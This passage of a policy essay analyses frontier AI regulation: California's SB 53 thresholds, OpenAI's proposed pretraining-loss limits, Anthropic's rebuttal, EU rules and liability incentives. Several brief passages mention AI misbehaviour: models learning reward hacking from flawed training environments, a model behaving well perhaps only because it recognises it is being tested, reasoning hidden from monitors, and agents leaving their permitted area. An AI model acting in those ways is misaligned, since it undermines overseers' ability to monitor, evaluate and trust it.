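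Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and Kaplan's disclosure supports this approach. A crude threshold works reasonably well if officials can reassess models on either side of it, as they can in Europe, but it works badly as the whole definition of a dangerous model.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

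The statute sets a numerical threshold for severity but describes likelihood only in words, with no rule for deciding what counts as "material". Two developers could therefore agree that an attack might kill 1,000 people and still disagree about whether a one in 10,000 chance of it is material.

The single-incident rule matters most for cyberattacks. If criminals used a model to attack 1,000 companies separately and caused $2 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the limit. A prosecutor could argue that a coordinated campaign was one incident. PolicyRisk notes that a fall in share value isn't property damage, so stock-market losses after an attack wouldn't count toward the limit.

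Even so, the definition makes some disputes easier. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that developers promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it. Under California's definition, a critic can ask whether a company has considered an accident that kills 60 people, and the company can't reply that it meant only larger accidents.

### A limit based on predicting text

A limit that companies are still negotiating is easier to challenge than one in a statute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing a limit on pretraining loss.

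Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, across a huge collection of writing. Developers then test it on text it hasn't seen. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 10%, so the loss is −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77. Perplexity converts this loss to e^0.77, or about 2.15, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among 2.15 options. A better predictor has a lower loss.

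In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process of prediction. Loss summarises broad ability in one number and keeps falling after ordinary tests become too easy. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, although he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

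OpenAI's models are close to that range. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November has a loss of 0.732. Another improvement of the same size would bring the loss to 0.703.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, which let critics examine them, even though they would also help competitors judge the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might result from how OpenAI measured the losses. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted to using a small amount of test text.

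Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and reports a loss of 0.92 per token. The other divides it into 1,700 tokens and reports 0.71. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.80 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim thinks a simple comparison would therefore be unfair to Anthropic, because its models use many more tokens per word. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the companies would still have to test on the same text.

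### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Twelve days after Pachocki's proposal, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in return. He agreed that loss was an excellent research tool and that companies should share it, but he gave three reasons not to rely on it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with the finished models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index:

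| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable because each company uses its own text and units. But among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

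Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the frontier gained 10 points a year, a limit on loss would still allow a gain of about 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.5. Closed models may behave differently, especially if a limit made companies put more effort into everything except pretraining. This result weakens Pachocki's proposal, but cutting the pace in half would still be a substantial slowdown.

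Kaplan's second objection is an unusual version of Goodhart's law, because a developer would want its result to look worse. 机器之心 lists ways to do this, such as changing how training winds down or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished product could be just as good, and customers never see the loss, so a bad loss would do the developer almost no harm. By contrast, a company that made its finished model score badly on ability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

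That argument is weaker for the models that worry Kaplan most. Only employees use them, so a company could make one look weak by testing it carelessly without disappointing customers. Anthropic's index also needs agreed rules before it could serve as a shared limit. For Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings.

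In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think developers could game the limit, but they consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit involves a definite measurement. They would accept a limit on loss as one part of a larger agreement.

The third drawback is that the limit might make AI more dangerous. Companies unable to improve pretraining would probably give smaller models more intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways.

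As evidence, Kaplan compared four models that had gone through the same later training. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the next two scored 3.10 and 2.79. Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. But Fable was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised this one. The evidence is also weak because it covers only four models from one company.

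OpenAI has the opposite fear, that a model with stronger pretraining may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, leaving monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that this has begun to happen but expects that stronger models will also make better monitors. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures. Faisal lists them as a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessors have.

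This exchange supports the people who want more numbers. OpenAI published its losses, and within two weeks a competitor used them to show that the proposed limit would have stopped the wrong model. Kaplan's own index and his strong interest in the outcome helped. It also helped that nobody had adopted the limit yet, so Pachocki could accept the criticism without breaking a promise or changing a law.

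### What companies must report, and to whom

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Under SB 53, companies choose how to manage their risks but must describe what they do.

The main public documents are a framework explaining how a large developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can therefore satisfy the law with a rating such as "very low", without providing a probability, a number of trials or a confidence interval.

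The more sensitive reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office also takes reports from the public.

The California Legislature exempted both kinds of report, and reports from employees, from the state's public records law, so a journalist couldn't get them through a records request the way ProPublica got the COMPAS scores. From January 2027 the public will get yearly reports that anonymise and combine the information, according to ZwillGen. If a yearly report recorded six incidents, a reader might not be able to tell whether six companies had one each or one company had all six.

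The EU gives officials more information than SB 53 does, and the public less. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code therefore requires something close to a capability threshold, which SB 53 does not, but each company defines its own tiers and outsiders may never see them.

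Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

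A member of the public who finds a mistake in a transparency report can complain, but neither system requires the company to reply to them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They write that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They think the law helps with this dilemma by producing evidence for better rules later. They say its approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims, but they also want California to develop better ways to assess models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.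 They and ARI are partly describing different powers. The attorney general can sue a company after a tip, which is different from an inspector regularly checking its work.

Singer and colleagues also argue that California's first choices about which companies to cover and how much detail to require will shape its approach for years. That is a good reason to revisit the 10^26 threshold soon. The people available to do this work move between government and industry. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works for OpenAI.

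New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. In November, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Anthropic's proposal for federal law would add some of the missing checks. An independent evaluator would read the full risk report, question the company, and publish a review of its reasoning and redactions. A government agency could rate evaluators for rigour and randomly assign the best ones to companies, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one. Readers of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone who had read the full report.

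But companies could still remove trade secrets, and evaluators couldn't disclose confidential information, so the proposal might not have changed much in METR's heavily redacted November study.

### Safety claims under legal investigation

Courts and investigators can demand evidence that a company would not publish voluntarily. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has to answer a lawsuit, unlike a critic's blog post, and both sides can normally demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

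The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony from companies without suing them. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), said that the agency had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. If a company advertised that its safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, the agency could ask for the tests behind that figure.

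California's central allegation doesn't depend on a figure of this kind, because a state can argue that safeguards were inadequate and the harm was foreseeable without disputing a test score. Anthropic came closer to using a number when it said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress, but that statement doesn't include the estimate behind it.

That wording was consistent with the "not yet" in the public risk report, but more alarming. A company selling shares can be liable for leaving out an important danger, so it has a strong reason to warn investors about anything that might happen. In a risk report, the company has to justify what it is already doing, so it has more reason to emphasise that the threshold has not yet been reached.

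Liability can push companies towards vagueness because a specific claim is easier to prove false. If a company states that its model failed in 2% of tests and its records show 6%, a lawyer can disprove the claim with the records alone. Disputing a claim that failures were "rare" would take much longer. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Even with that exception, a cautious lawyer would probably still advise the company to say "rare" instead of 2%.

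Vague statements can also expose a company to lawsuits. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can mislead investors if the document omits important facts about how the company formed that opinion. If a prospectus called a risk "very low" on the basis of a survey like Anthropic's, an investor could argue that the company should have disclosed which answers respondents could choose from. The ruling gives companies a reason to explain the basis for their opinions even when they give no number.

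Internal measurements create a harder problem because they can become evidence against the company that made them. Suppose a company tests an agent 200 times and it leaves its permitted area in three runs, a rate of 1.5%. If the company then runs 1,000 agents, it should expect about 15 to do the same. After an accident, that calculation would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A company that never ran the test would have no such figure. A court might well decide that not testing was negligent, but a manager worried about next year's lawsuits could still prefer not to test.

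How liability affects risk measurement depends on what else the law requires. If companies may choose whether to measure a risk and how to describe the result, the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to measure less and describe results more vaguely. A law could remove that choice by requiring them to run specified tests and report the number of trials and failures. A company that skipped the tests or reported only that failures were "rare" would then be breaking the law, even if nothing had gone wrong.
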